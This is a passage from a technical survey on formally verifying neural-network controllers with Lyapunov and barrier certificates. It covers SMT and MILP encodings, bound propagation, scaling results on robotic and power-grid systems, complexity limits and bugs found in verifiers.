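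Many systems involve sines or exponentials, and many networks use smooth non-polynomial neurons such as the hyperbolic tangent. For these, researchers often use dReal, which works with intervals. It computes bounds on the expressions in the formula over a box of states, discards the box if the bounds rule out a violation, and otherwise splits it. Splitting cannot go on forever, so the user sets a tolerance δ, which was 10⁻⁶ in Peruffo and colleagues' experiments. dReal then gives one of two answers:

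- "unsat" means that no state satisfies the formula, exactly as with Z3.
- "δ-sat" means that some state satisfies a version of the formula with every inequality loosened by δ. The original formula may or may not have a solution.

A procedure with these two guarantees is δ-complete. Because the formula describes violations, the procedure may reject a valid certificate over a false counterexample, but it cannot accept an invalid one. Peruffo and colleagues welcome false counterexamples as extra training data that makes the next candidate more robust. However, dReal may keep rejecting a valid candidate that satisfies its conditions by less than the tolerance, and Edwards and colleagues warn that the loop may therefore fail to terminate. Training the candidate to satisfy its conditions by a margin, as Zhao and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

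### The excluded neighbourhood of the target

This problem occurs near the target for every Lyapunov function, because V and dV/dt both shrink to zero there. With V = x² and δ = 10⁻⁶, the loosened formula includes every state where −2x²(1 − x²) ≥ −10⁻⁶, which holds for |x| up to about 0.0007. A smaller δ shrinks this interval, but some interval remains for any δ > 0, so dReal can answer "δ-sat" even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

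The common remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the search. Edwards and colleagues do this whenever they check a Lyapunov function with dReal, but not when they use Z3. If the excluded interval is |x| < 0.001, dV/dt is about −2 × 10⁻⁶ at its edge and lower still over the rest of the search region, 0.001 < |x| ≤ 0.9. The check can now succeed. It proves that every trajectory starting within 0.9 of the target comes within 0.001 of it and stays there, but not that the trajectory converges to the target.

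In more than one dimension, the system can end up in a set larger than the neighbourhood the user removed. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the user removes a ball of radius 0.001 around the target. The largest value of V in the ball is 10⁻⁴, so the proof shows only that the system ends up where V ≤ 10⁻⁴, a set that extends to 0.01 along the x₁ axis, ten times as far as the ball. With distances in metres, this doesn't matter for a robot that has to park within five centimetres of its target. But a safety case that claims convergence to the target itself needs a separate argument that the system continues from this set to the target, typically based on a linear approximation of the dynamics nearby. Barrier functions largely avoid the issue because their derivative condition applies only where B = 0, which is normally well away from the target.

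### Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output y = max(0, x) for a weighted input x. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a MILP can represent it exactly. Suppose that x lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 over the region of interest. The encoding introduces a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

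- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ uz
- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x. Since y ≥ x as well, y = x, and y ≥ 0 then means x cannot be negative. If z = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x then means x cannot be positive. The constraints therefore hold exactly when y = max(0, x). A neuron whose input never changes sign over the region needs no z, because its output there is always x or always 0.

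The solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxation admits impossible outputs. With l = −2, u = 3 and x = 1, for example, it allows y to reach 1.8, although the true value is 1. If the relaxed problem contains no violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound, which fixes some z at 0 and then at 1 and treats each case separately. Tighter values of l and u mean fewer cases, and bound propagation is a common way to compute them. The bounds must be valid, because a u that is too small would remove real states from the search and could hide a violation.

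MILP suits systems that move in discrete steps, with the next state given by x′ = f(x, π(x)). The Lyapunov condition then concerns the difference V(x′) − V(x) rather than a derivative. An engineer can encode the controller, the dynamics and the certificate in one program and maximise this difference over the region. A negative maximum proves that V falls at every step. If the maximum is zero or positive, the solver returns the worst violation, which tends to be more useful for retraining than an arbitrary one.

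All of this requires the dynamics to be piecewise linear as well. When they are not, the engineer can replace each nonlinear term with linear bounds that enclose it. In the running example, suppose 0 < x ≤ 0.9. The crude bound x³ ≤ 0.729 gives dx/dt ≤ −x + 0.729, which is positive at x = 0.5, so the check reports a false violation. The sloping bound x³ ≤ 0.81x gives dx/dt ≤ −0.19x, which is negative throughout, so the proof succeeds. Loose bounds cause false alarms, and tighter ones usually require cutting the region into more pieces. In 2021, Hongkai Dai and co-authors instead trained ReLU networks to imitate the dynamics of pendulum and quadrotor models, then verified the closed loop with the network in place of the dynamics. Such a proof applies to the network, and the engineer still has to bound the network's error.

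*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a spacecraft docking problem in which the standard equations of relative orbital motion are already linear. The speed limit is nonlinear because it depends on the length of the velocity vector and the distance to the other craft, so it replaces the limit with a linear approximation. The proof still holds for the original limit only if the approximation errs towards classing safe states as unsafe, and an assessor would want to see that it does.

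### Barrier conditions at the kinks of a ReLU network

In continuous time, the barrier condition uses the slope of the certificate B, but a ReLU network has no slope at its kinks, the states where some neuron switches on or off. Several earlier methods took the slope of a ReLU to be a step function, 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and applied the standard theorem. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that the theorem does not apply because it assumes a continuously differentiable function.

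The shortcut can go wrong, for example, with the network B = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which computes x itself and so has slope 1 everywhere. Taking each ReLU's slope as 0 at its kink gives B a calculated slope of 0 at x = 0. If dx/dt = −1, the calculated dB/dt there is also 0, so a check for dB/dt ≥ 0 passes even though the state is leaving the safe set.

Ren and colleagues replace the shortcut with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and in region i the function is linear, B(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. Only some regions matter, namely those that contain a full piece of the boundary B = 0 (a segment of a line in two dimensions, a patch of surface in three) and do not merely touch it at a corner. The set B ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if, in every such region,

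wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state x of the region where B(x) = 0.

The regions include their edges, so a state at a kink must satisfy the inequality of every relevant region that meets there. The theorem also assumes that the set where B ≥ 0 has an interior and no stray lower-dimensional pieces, and that its boundary is the set of states where B = 0.

For example, a ReLU network can compute B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| exactly. The set B ≥ 0 is a diamond with a corner at (1, 0). If the dynamics are the rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁, the state at this corner moves straight up. Below the corner, the slope of B is (−1, 1), which gives wᵢ · f = 1 and satisfies the inequality. Above it, the slope is (−1, −1), which gives −1 and violates the inequality. The violation is real, because any upward movement from the corner leaves the diamond. A check that used only the lower region's slope would miss it.

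To apply the condition, Ren and colleagues' algorithm takes one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then moves to neighbouring regions that are also on the boundary until none is left. A previous exact method also had to examine the combinations of regions that meet at a point, of which there are 1,023 when ten regions meet. The new condition requires at most one check per region.

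Since the condition is both necessary and sufficient, a violation refutes the certificate. When a method's condition is only sufficient, a violation may mean that the certificate is bad or that the test is too strict for a good one to pass. When the dynamics are not polynomial, a "δ-sat" answer from dReal still does not refute the certificate, so Ren and colleagues first use an optimiser to look for a state with a negative value, and use dReal to seek a proof only if the optimiser finds none.

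### What the experiments achieved

Dawson and colleagues report that Chang, Roohi and Gao used dReal as their verifier in 2019. Training the controller together with the Lyapunov function gave a larger region of attraction than either a standard linear controller or the sum-of-squares method.

Zhao and colleagues' 2020 experiments covered five models with two or three state variables. Each controller had five hidden neurons, and each barrier function had ten. iSAT3, another interval-based SMT solver, checked the two-dimensional models in 5 to 15 seconds each. The three-dimensional models took longer, with 22 minutes for a bicycle and 101 minutes for an academic example.

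In the same year, Peruffo and colleagues showed that feeding counterexamples back into training can save data and time. On a three-dimensional obstacle-avoidance model, an earlier method by Zhao's group had trained once on about 2.1 million samples, which took 53 minutes. Peruffo's loop started from 500 samples and finished training in 20 seconds, and the solver then checked the result in a hundredth of a second. Peruffo and colleagues also used Z3 to check polynomial candidates that a sum-of-squares tool had produced for five of their eight models. Z3 confirmed one, refuted another, and reached the 60-second limit on the other three.

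The largest model had eight state variables, and the loop certified it in under three minutes. This was a relatively easy case because the differential equation was linear and the certificate was a network of two neurons with linear activations, so its boundary was flat.

The same group combined its work on Lyapunov and barrier functions in the first version of Fossil in 2021. Edwards and colleagues tested its successor on 26 benchmarks, running each ten times from different random starting weights. Nearly all the systems had two or three state variables, hidden layers had between 4 and 16 neurons, and almost all the controllers were linear. On most benchmarks, the tool succeeded in at least nine runs out of ten and took less than a minute on average, although the averages leave out failed runs. On the one eight-dimensional system, again with a linear certificate, it succeeded in seven runs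 out of ten. The lowest success rate was 50%, on a system that, like Ahmadi and Parrilo's, has no global polynomial Lyapunov function.

Mandal and colleagues studied a harder kind of controller, a ReLU network trained by reinforcement learning to dock one spacecraft with another. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30. They sought a single function to prove both that the spacecraft reaches the docking area and that it never exceeds the speed limit on the way. They checked it with Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, using its link to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

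Simulations had already suggested that safety would be the difficult part. In 4,000 runs per network size, all but the smallest controller docked almost every time, but one with two layers of 32 neurons stayed safe in only 5% of runs. With a limit of 12 hours per attempt, the ordinary loop produced one verified certificate in 25 attempts, for the smallest set of starting positions. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's value by hand inside the docking area and the unsafe set, so the network had less to learn and the verifier had less to check. The loop then succeeded in all five attempts for starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis, taking about two hours on average, and in two of five attempts for 3 metres. It failed at 4 metres and beyond.

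They also chained certificates, so that one controller brings the spacecraft into a region from which another, already verified, can take over. A chain of five reached 11 metres in 5.7 hours of computing. That figure is the sum of the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the total computing time was considerably longer.

Ren and colleagues checked barrier networks that someone had already trained, so their times exclude training.

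| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Proved valid | Refuted | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 (nonlinear) | 2 | 32 to 192 | 5 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| Complex (nonlinear) | 3 | 32 to 192 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d (linear) | 4 | 16 to 48 | 5 | 2 | 6.3 hours |
| Decay (nonlinear) | 6 | 16 to 24 | 2 | 2 | 8.6 hours |

The method determined whether each of the 24 networks was a valid certificate, and seven were not. The earlier exact method verified only five, all for the two-dimensional system, and those results depend on an optimiser having found the true minimum each time. Dimension affected running time more than network size did. A network with 192 hidden neurons took 13 minutes in two dimensions, while one with 24 neurons took 8.6 hours in six dimensions.

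### What a successful run has proved

When a solver returns "unsat" for the barrier formula, every solution of the formula's equations that starts in its initial set avoids its unsafe set for as long as the solution stays in the region the solver searched. This restriction matters if the set B ≥ 0 reaches the edge of the region, because a trajectory could then leave and re-enter somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues prevented this in their examples by making the unsafe set a shell around the safe states, so a trajectory would have to cross the shell before leaving the region.

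To certify a particular set of starting states with a Lyapunov function, the solver must prove both that the three conditions hold on a region and that the starting states lie within a set V ≤ c inside that region. Fossil 2.0 estimates c from samples and then has the solver verify the containment, so a poor estimate can make the run fail but cannot make the result wrong.

Proofs about discrete steps apply only to the moments when the controller acts. Mandal and colleagues' certificate covers the spacecraft's speed at each step, so a safety case would need a further argument about the time between steps. Their proof of docking also gives only a loose limit on how long docking takes, because it requires the certificate's value to fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. If the values ranged from −10 to 1, the proof would allow 110 million steps before docking, although simulated controllers of similar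 size took 50 to 60 on average. Such a small required decrease also leaves little room for rounding errors.

The proof also covers only the property in the formula. Zhao and colleagues' first verified controller for the car kept it within 5 units of its path, as required, but in simulation the car settled far from the path. Likewise, if Ren and colleagues' method finds a state where the boundary condition fails, this shows only that the set being checked is not forward invariant. The system may still be safe, and another function may prove it.

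## How far verification scales

Verification takes longer when the network has more neurons, and usually much longer when the system has more state variables, as Ren and colleagues showed with exact checks. Newer methods replace exact reasoning with guaranteed bounds that are faster to compute, and some exploit special structure in the system. A safety case can use a proof only if one of these methods can handle its system.

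### Why exact checks slow down

In the worst case, a MILP solver must check both the on and off settings of every ReLU neuron whose input can change sign, so each such neuron doubles the number of cases. The 60 hidden neurons in Mandal and colleagues' docking certificate allow 2⁶⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10¹⁸.

Most of these patterns never occur, because a few state variables cannot switch 60 neurons independently. A single layer of N neurons cuts a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 linear pieces, which is 18,529 for 192 neurons. In six dimensions, a layer of only 24 neurons can produce 190,051 pieces. This helps explain why dimension mattered more than network size in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

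SMT solvers also scale poorly with dimension. The worst-case running time of Z3's exact method for polynomials grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If dReal has to cut each axis into ten pieces, it produces 100 boxes in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in their tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, that SMT and MILP solvers make little use of graphics processors. Their own verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on such hardware. This gain is large but limited, because with ten pieces per axis, each additional state variable multiplies the number of boxes by ten. A ten-thousandfold speed-up therefore allows four more state variables.

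### Bounds over a whole box

Bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the expression is positive at every state in the box, so there is no need to compute its exact minimum.

In the running example, with V = x², the Lyapunov condition requires −dV/dt = 2x²(1 − x²) to be positive. If the box is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, x² is at least 0.01 and 1 − x² is at least 0.19, so the expression is at least 2 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0038. This bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.0198, but it is positive, so it proves the condition for the whole box in one step.

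The same calculation fails if someone first multiplies the expression out to 2x² − 2x⁴. The first term is at least 0.02 and the second is at most 1.3122, which gives a lower bound of about −1.29. Interval arithmetic combines the first term's value at x = 0.1 with the second's at x = 0.9, even though both terms depend on the same x.

Linear bounds preserve some of that dependence. The curve 2x² lies above each of its tangents, and over this interval 2x⁴ lies below the line 1.64x − 0.1638, which joins its endpoints. The tangent at x = 0.5 is 2x − 0.5, so the expression is at least 0.36x − 0.3362, which has a lowest value of −0.30 on the interval. Moving the tangent to x = 0.41 raises the bound to −0.17. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to this kind of tuning.

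α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the dynamics and the certificate as one long calculation F(x) made of elementary operations. To bound it over a box, the verifier

1. finds a range for the input of each operation,
2. chooses a straight line below and a straight line above each nonlinear operation over that range,
3. starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each operation with its lower line where its coefficient is positive and its upper line where it is negative, and
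4. arrives at F(x) ≥ a · x + b, whose minimum over the box is at a corner that the signs of a identify.

A small network shows why working backwards helps. The function B = 1 − |x| can be written with two ReLU neurons as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 2, the neurons are at most 2 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives B ≥ −2. The neurons are also bounded above by the lines (2/3)(x + 1) and (2 − x)/3. Substituting these lines gives B ≥ −(x + 1)/3, which is at least −1 on this range, and −1 is the true minimum of B.

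Continuous-time conditions are harder to verify because they multiply the certificate's slope by the dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the network's slope layer by layer and uses McCormick relaxation to replace the products with linear bounds. If p₀ and q₀ are lower bounds on p and q, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. The error of this linear bound is (p − p₀)(q − q₀), so halving the ranges of both factors cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

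### Splitting the undecided boxes

When a bound is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the box and tries again on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. For 2x² − 2x⁴, the interval bound over a box from a to b is 2a² − 2b⁴, which is positive only if a > b². Repeated halving of the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore ends with six pieces that together prove the condition:

- 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7
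- 0.7 to 0.8
- 0.8 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.9

The procedure examines 11 boxes, including the five it had to split. Linear bounds with well-chosen tangents need only two pieces, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but can avoid many splits, especially in higher dimensions. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating its "on" and "off" cases separately.

Splitting does not remove the difficulty at the target, which also affects dReal. In one example, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, verifying that the next value of V is less than 0.9 V + 10⁻⁶. If the system stays in the box, this guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero.

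### Conditions on a level set

A barrier function's derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and those points are not known in advance. The verifier can instead check that, on each box, the bounds show either that B is never zero or that dB/dt is positive throughout.

Take B = 0.81 − x² in the running example, over the interval from 0 to 1.2. Then dB/dt is 2x²(1 − x²), which is negative beyond 1. Five boxes suffice:

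| Values of x | Range of B | Lower bound on dB/dt | Why the box passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.17 to 0.81 | not needed | B is never zero |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.243 | B rises |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | −0.093 to 0 | 0.158 | B rises |
| 0.95 to 1 | −0.19 to −0.093 | not needed | B is never zero |
| 1 to 1.2 | −0.63 to −0.19 | not needed | B is never zero |

The small boxes cluster around the boundary. Vertovec and colleagues use a similar test for control barrier functions. They divide the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each region passes if B is negative throughout it, or if some permitted input satisfies the control condition throughout it. They split any undecided region along its longest edge.

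*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) verifies Lyapunov functions by testing the band where V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂. A box passes if it lies entirely outside the band or if V decreases along trajectories throughout it. The paper also checks that no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ can leave the search region. Together these conditions prove that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

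Their verifier can adjust the thresholds during the run. Suppose it starts the running example with c₂ = 1.1 and finds a violation at x = 1, where V = 1. It lowers c₂ to just below 1 and continues without rechecking the boxes that have already passed, because the new band lies inside the old one. Earlier methods repeated the whole check for each trial threshold.

### Results for general nonlinear systems

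Li and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions in two stages. The first stage relies on Vladimir Zubov's theorem about a function W that is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. W must satisfy ∇W · f = −Ψ(1 − W), where Ψ is positive away from the target. In the running example, W = x² satisfies this equation with Ψ = 2x², and the set where W < 1 is the true region of attraction, |x| < 1.

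A network trained to approximate W therefore indicates where the region of attraction probably ends, so the learner can sample on both sides of that edge. Random sampling can miss the region when it is a tiny part of the space. For a cart balancing a pole, the region filled less than 1% of the final training box, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it. The second stage trains the network to remove counterexamples. On the cart, neither counterexample training alone nor two-stage training with random samples produced a verifiable certificate.

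For each system with two state variables, the final check took 3 to 4 seconds, compared with between 2 minutes and 11 hours for dReal. For the cart, which has four state variables, the check took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six, Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it. The proof took 58 hours, covers a band just 10⁻⁵ wide in V, and does not show that the quadrotor settles.

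Going from two to four variables multiplied the verification time by about 19,000. The systems also differ in other ways, so this factor is not a general rule, but if it applied again, a full proof for six variables would take more than 40 years. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to loose linear bounds on products. For a full quadrotor, which has twelve variables, their search often still found violations after prolonged training, yet more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. The simulations are useful statistical evidence about the controller, but the function is not a valid certificate.

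Vertovec and colleagues concentrated on larger networks, verifying control barrier functions for six systems with two to four state variables. The networks were smooth and had 128 to 512 hidden neurons. dReal timed out on two of the four networks they gave it. Their slowest check covered about three million regions and took 36 minutes on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Verifying the 512-neuron network took under three minutes, so a large certificate need not be a serious obstacle when the system has few variables.

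### Training networks that are easy to verify

A network may satisfy a condition by a wide margin and still be hard to verify because its bounds are loose. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the loss. Because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, the learner can adjust the weights to reduce the worst violation that the bounds allow over each box.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024), Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang split the most difficult boxes during training. Their controller for the six-variable quadrotor was more than five times faster to verify than one from a learner–verifier loop. Li and colleagues later found that Shi's method gave a region of attraction about 19 times larger by volume than the loop's, but it succeeded in four of five runs, while the loop succeeded in all five. Both methods work in discrete time,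 so neither has to multiply a slope by the dynamics.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) do without a separate verifier in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. At every training step, they enclose the unsafe states, the starting states and the set where the barrier function B is zero in simple shapes, and compute guaranteed bounds over each shape. If the loss reaches zero, all three barrier conditions hold and training stops.

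Set-based training penalizes the earlier bad candidate, B = 1.21 − x², which had zero loss because no sample fell near x = 1.1. One of the sets must now contain that state. Over the interval from 1.05 to 1.15, for example, the lower bound on dB/dt is −0.85, so the loss is positive.

Set-based training certified all 13 benchmarks, which had two to nine state variables, in all ten runs of each. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds, including training. On Peruffo's eight-variable linear system, it took 1 second, while Fossil took 48 and succeeded in only eight of ten runs. Fossil was faster on a system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for set-based training.

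Kranzlmüller and colleagues also compared different networks, none with more than ten hidden neurons. On a four-variable linear system, a linear certificate succeeded every time, while a network with two hidden layers of five neurons never succeeded in more than half its runs. On the exponential system, the linear certificate always failed, but the deeper network succeeded in 90% of runs with the best settings. The certificate therefore still has to suit the problem, even with better training.

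### Systems built from similar parts

A fleet of vehicles has too many state variables for a single certificate, but each vehicle interacts mainly with its neighbours. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each vehicle its own Lyapunov function and bound how much its neighbours can increase it. A condition on the table of these influences ensures that the whole fleet settles.

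For two vehicles, suppose a verifier has proved that

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ shrinks at a rate of at least 1, so both vehicles settle. If each vehicle's influence on the other were 3 instead of 1, the sum could grow and the argument would fail. Each inequality involves only one vehicle and its neighbours, so the computation needed to verify it depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the size of the fleet.

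The same certificates can apply to a larger fleet if it repeats the same local pattern. Zhou and colleagues reuse a small platoon's certificate for a platoon of 300 vehicles. But the guarantee may weaken as the platoon grows. If we extend the example to a line in which every vehicle has an influence of 1 on the vehicles ahead and behind, the guaranteed rate of settling falls from 1 for two vehicles to about 0.0001 for 300. The local proofs remain correct, but anyone relying on quick recovery in a safety case would have to check the rate for the full platoon.

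### Monotone systems

The largest verified systems are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Traffic often behaves this way, since adding cars to one road does not reduce the number on any road a moment later.

Checking a box takes very little computation when the system is monotone. In steps of 0.1, the running example becomes x′ = 0.9x + 0.1x³, which is monotone. The state 0.9 moves to 0.8829, so every state from 0 to 0.9 moves to 0.8829 or less, and one calculation covers the whole interval. A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but the top corner alone gives the largest possible next state.

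In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use barrier functions that are also monotone, with low values for safe states. For each box of states, they check that if the barrier's value at the bottom corner is within the safe limit, its value after the system moves from the top corner is too. This requires only a simulator, not the system's equations. They also prove that requiring monotone barrier functions does not reduce the set of systems that can be certified, provided that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

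Certifying a freeway model with 1,000 state variables took 9 minutes, and certifying a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a European power grid, took 13 minutes. The oscillator network needed only 13,666 simulator queries. Fossil 2.0 succeeded on a population model with two state variables but did not finish within 12 hours on the version with three.

These figures depend on favourable conditions. The number of queries grows in proportion to dimension only if the number of boxes stays fixed, and a two-variable traffic example needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate used a lookahead of only one step. The oscillator problem has a separate control input at every oscillator, which makes it easier than its dimension suggests.

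The condition on unsafe states suits limits such as "no road may exceed this density". It excludes obstacles that a robot can pass on either side, because increasing a coordinate can move the robot from an unsafe state to a safe one. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings generally give looser bounds and can fail to prove a safe system safe. An assessor would also want evidence of monotonicity, since the method assumes it and a finite set of simulator queries cannot establish it.

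### Verified sizes and deployed systems

The table summarizes these results. Times for set-based training and monotone certificates include training. A dash in the network column means the published results do not list a network size with the time.

| Method and verifier | System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | What failed or remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training, α,β-CROWN | Pendulum and three others | 2 | – | 3 to 4 seconds | Convergence inside a small set around the target |
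| Two-stage training, α,β-CROWN | Cart and pole | 4 | – | 21 hours | Same; dReal gave no answer |
| Two-stage training, α,β-CROWN | Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | – | 58 hours | Convergence |
| Two-stage training, search only | Full quadrotor | 12 | – | no proof | Search found violations |
| Linear bounds for control barrier functions | Six benchmarks | 2 to 4 | 128 to 512 | 2 seconds to 36 minutes | dReal timed out on two of four |
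| Set-based training, built-in bounds | 13 benchmarks | 2 to 9 | up to 10 in comparison tests | 0.5 to 19 seconds | Deeper networks often failed to train |
| Monotone certificates, corner checks | Freeway | 1,000 | – | 9 minutes | Two other network designs failed |
| Monotone certificates, corner checks | Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | – | 13 minutes | Covers monotone systems only |

The number of state variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. A nine-variable benchmark took about a second, while a four-variable cart took most of a day. The benchmark needed only a barrier between two sets, but the cart had a nonlinear neural controller and needed a proof that it settles from any starting state in a large region.

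Many machines that companies want to deploy have more variables than the general systems that have been verified. A drone modeled as a rigid body has 12, not counting any for its motors or the wind. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a velocity for each joint. A humanoid with 30 joints has 72, including the position, orientation and motion of its body. A car in traffic adds several variables for every nearby vehicle.

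Controllers have grown even faster. OpenVLA, a robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the 512-neuron certificate above. OpenVLA also takes camera images as input, so a closed-loop proof would need a model of the image the camera would produce in each state.

A safety filter avoids the problem of controller size, because its proof leaves out the main controller. The state dimension and the accuracy of the state estimate the filter receives still matter. Current verifiers may already be sufficient for a machine with few variables that affect safety, such as a vehicle braking in a straight line.

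### What complexity theory rules out

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Researchers sometimes go beyond this established result and argue that complete verification can never scale. In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, for example, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) state that for some networks any complete verifier must take exponential time in the number of ReLU neurons, and call this "a barrier of the problem class".

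The reason is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has the form "a or b or c", where each letter stands for a variable or its negation. Give the network an input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, and write a negated variable as 1 − x. The network then adds up

- 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) for each clause, which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if all three parts are false, and
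- −(x − max(0, 2x − 1)) for each variable, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between.

A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a network with one neuron per clause and one per variable. If the formula has m clauses, the network's output reaches m only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below m could therefore solve 3-SAT.

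NP-hardness does not imply exponential time. An unconditional proof that every complete verifier needs exponential time would prove that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem. Claims of exponential time therefore usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n steps. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked by computer in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

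The refutation removes the standard reason for thinking that complete verification must take exponential time, but it does not provide a fast verifier. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ, but it still needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT also adds variables for the arithmetic on the weights, so there may be far more variables than neurons in the network, which could cancel any gain.

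Verification by sampling gets harder as dimension grows, whatever the hypothesis. If a verifier can only evaluate a function at chosen states and has a bound on how steep the function is, each evaluation covers a small neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods needed to fill a region grows exponentially with dimension. To do better, a verifier must use more information about the system, such as its equations, its division into parts or its monotonicity.

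We can also infer little from worst-case results about certificates trained to be easy to verify. Those results rely on networks constructed to encode hard 3-SAT problems, whereas certified training optimizes networks for tight bounds.

### A test that would settle the dispute

It is still an open question whether verification scales to systems that are neither monotone nor separable into weakly connected parts. A cart balancing a chain of hinged poles would be a good test, because every pole pulls on the others. With one, two, four and eight poles, the system has 4, 6, 10 and 18 state variables. Each version would need a neural controller and a complete continuous-time proof that the chain settles from a useful range of starting angles. All the checks would need to run on the same hardware.

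If verification time grew only as a modest power of the number of variables, and the 18-variable proof finished within days, sampling would not be the only option for machines of that size. Failure would be less conclusive, since a better algorithm might still succeed. Proving that sampling is the only option would require showing that every certificate for such a family of systems takes exponential time to check, however the designers train it.

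## Whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

The proofs in the last two sections all come from software. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, but soundness is proved for an algorithm, and a safety case relies on a program that implements it. That program usually uses a solver or numerical library that other people wrote. A mistake in the program, solver or library can make a bad certificate pass, and researchers have found such mistakes in the leading tools.

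### False proofs from established tools

Verifier bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. VNN-COMP, a regular competition for neural network verifiers, detects errors mainly by comparing the tools' answers. A counterexample from one tool shows that another tool's proof is wrong, but if no tool finds one, a false proof looks like a correct solution to a hard problem. This happened in 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a set involving vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No entrant could refute any of the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver. Marabou came second overall that year, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024).

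*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. It uses small classifiers trained to give the right label almost everywhere near a chosen input, but the wrong label at one planted point nearby. If a verifier reports that the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, the verifier has a bug.

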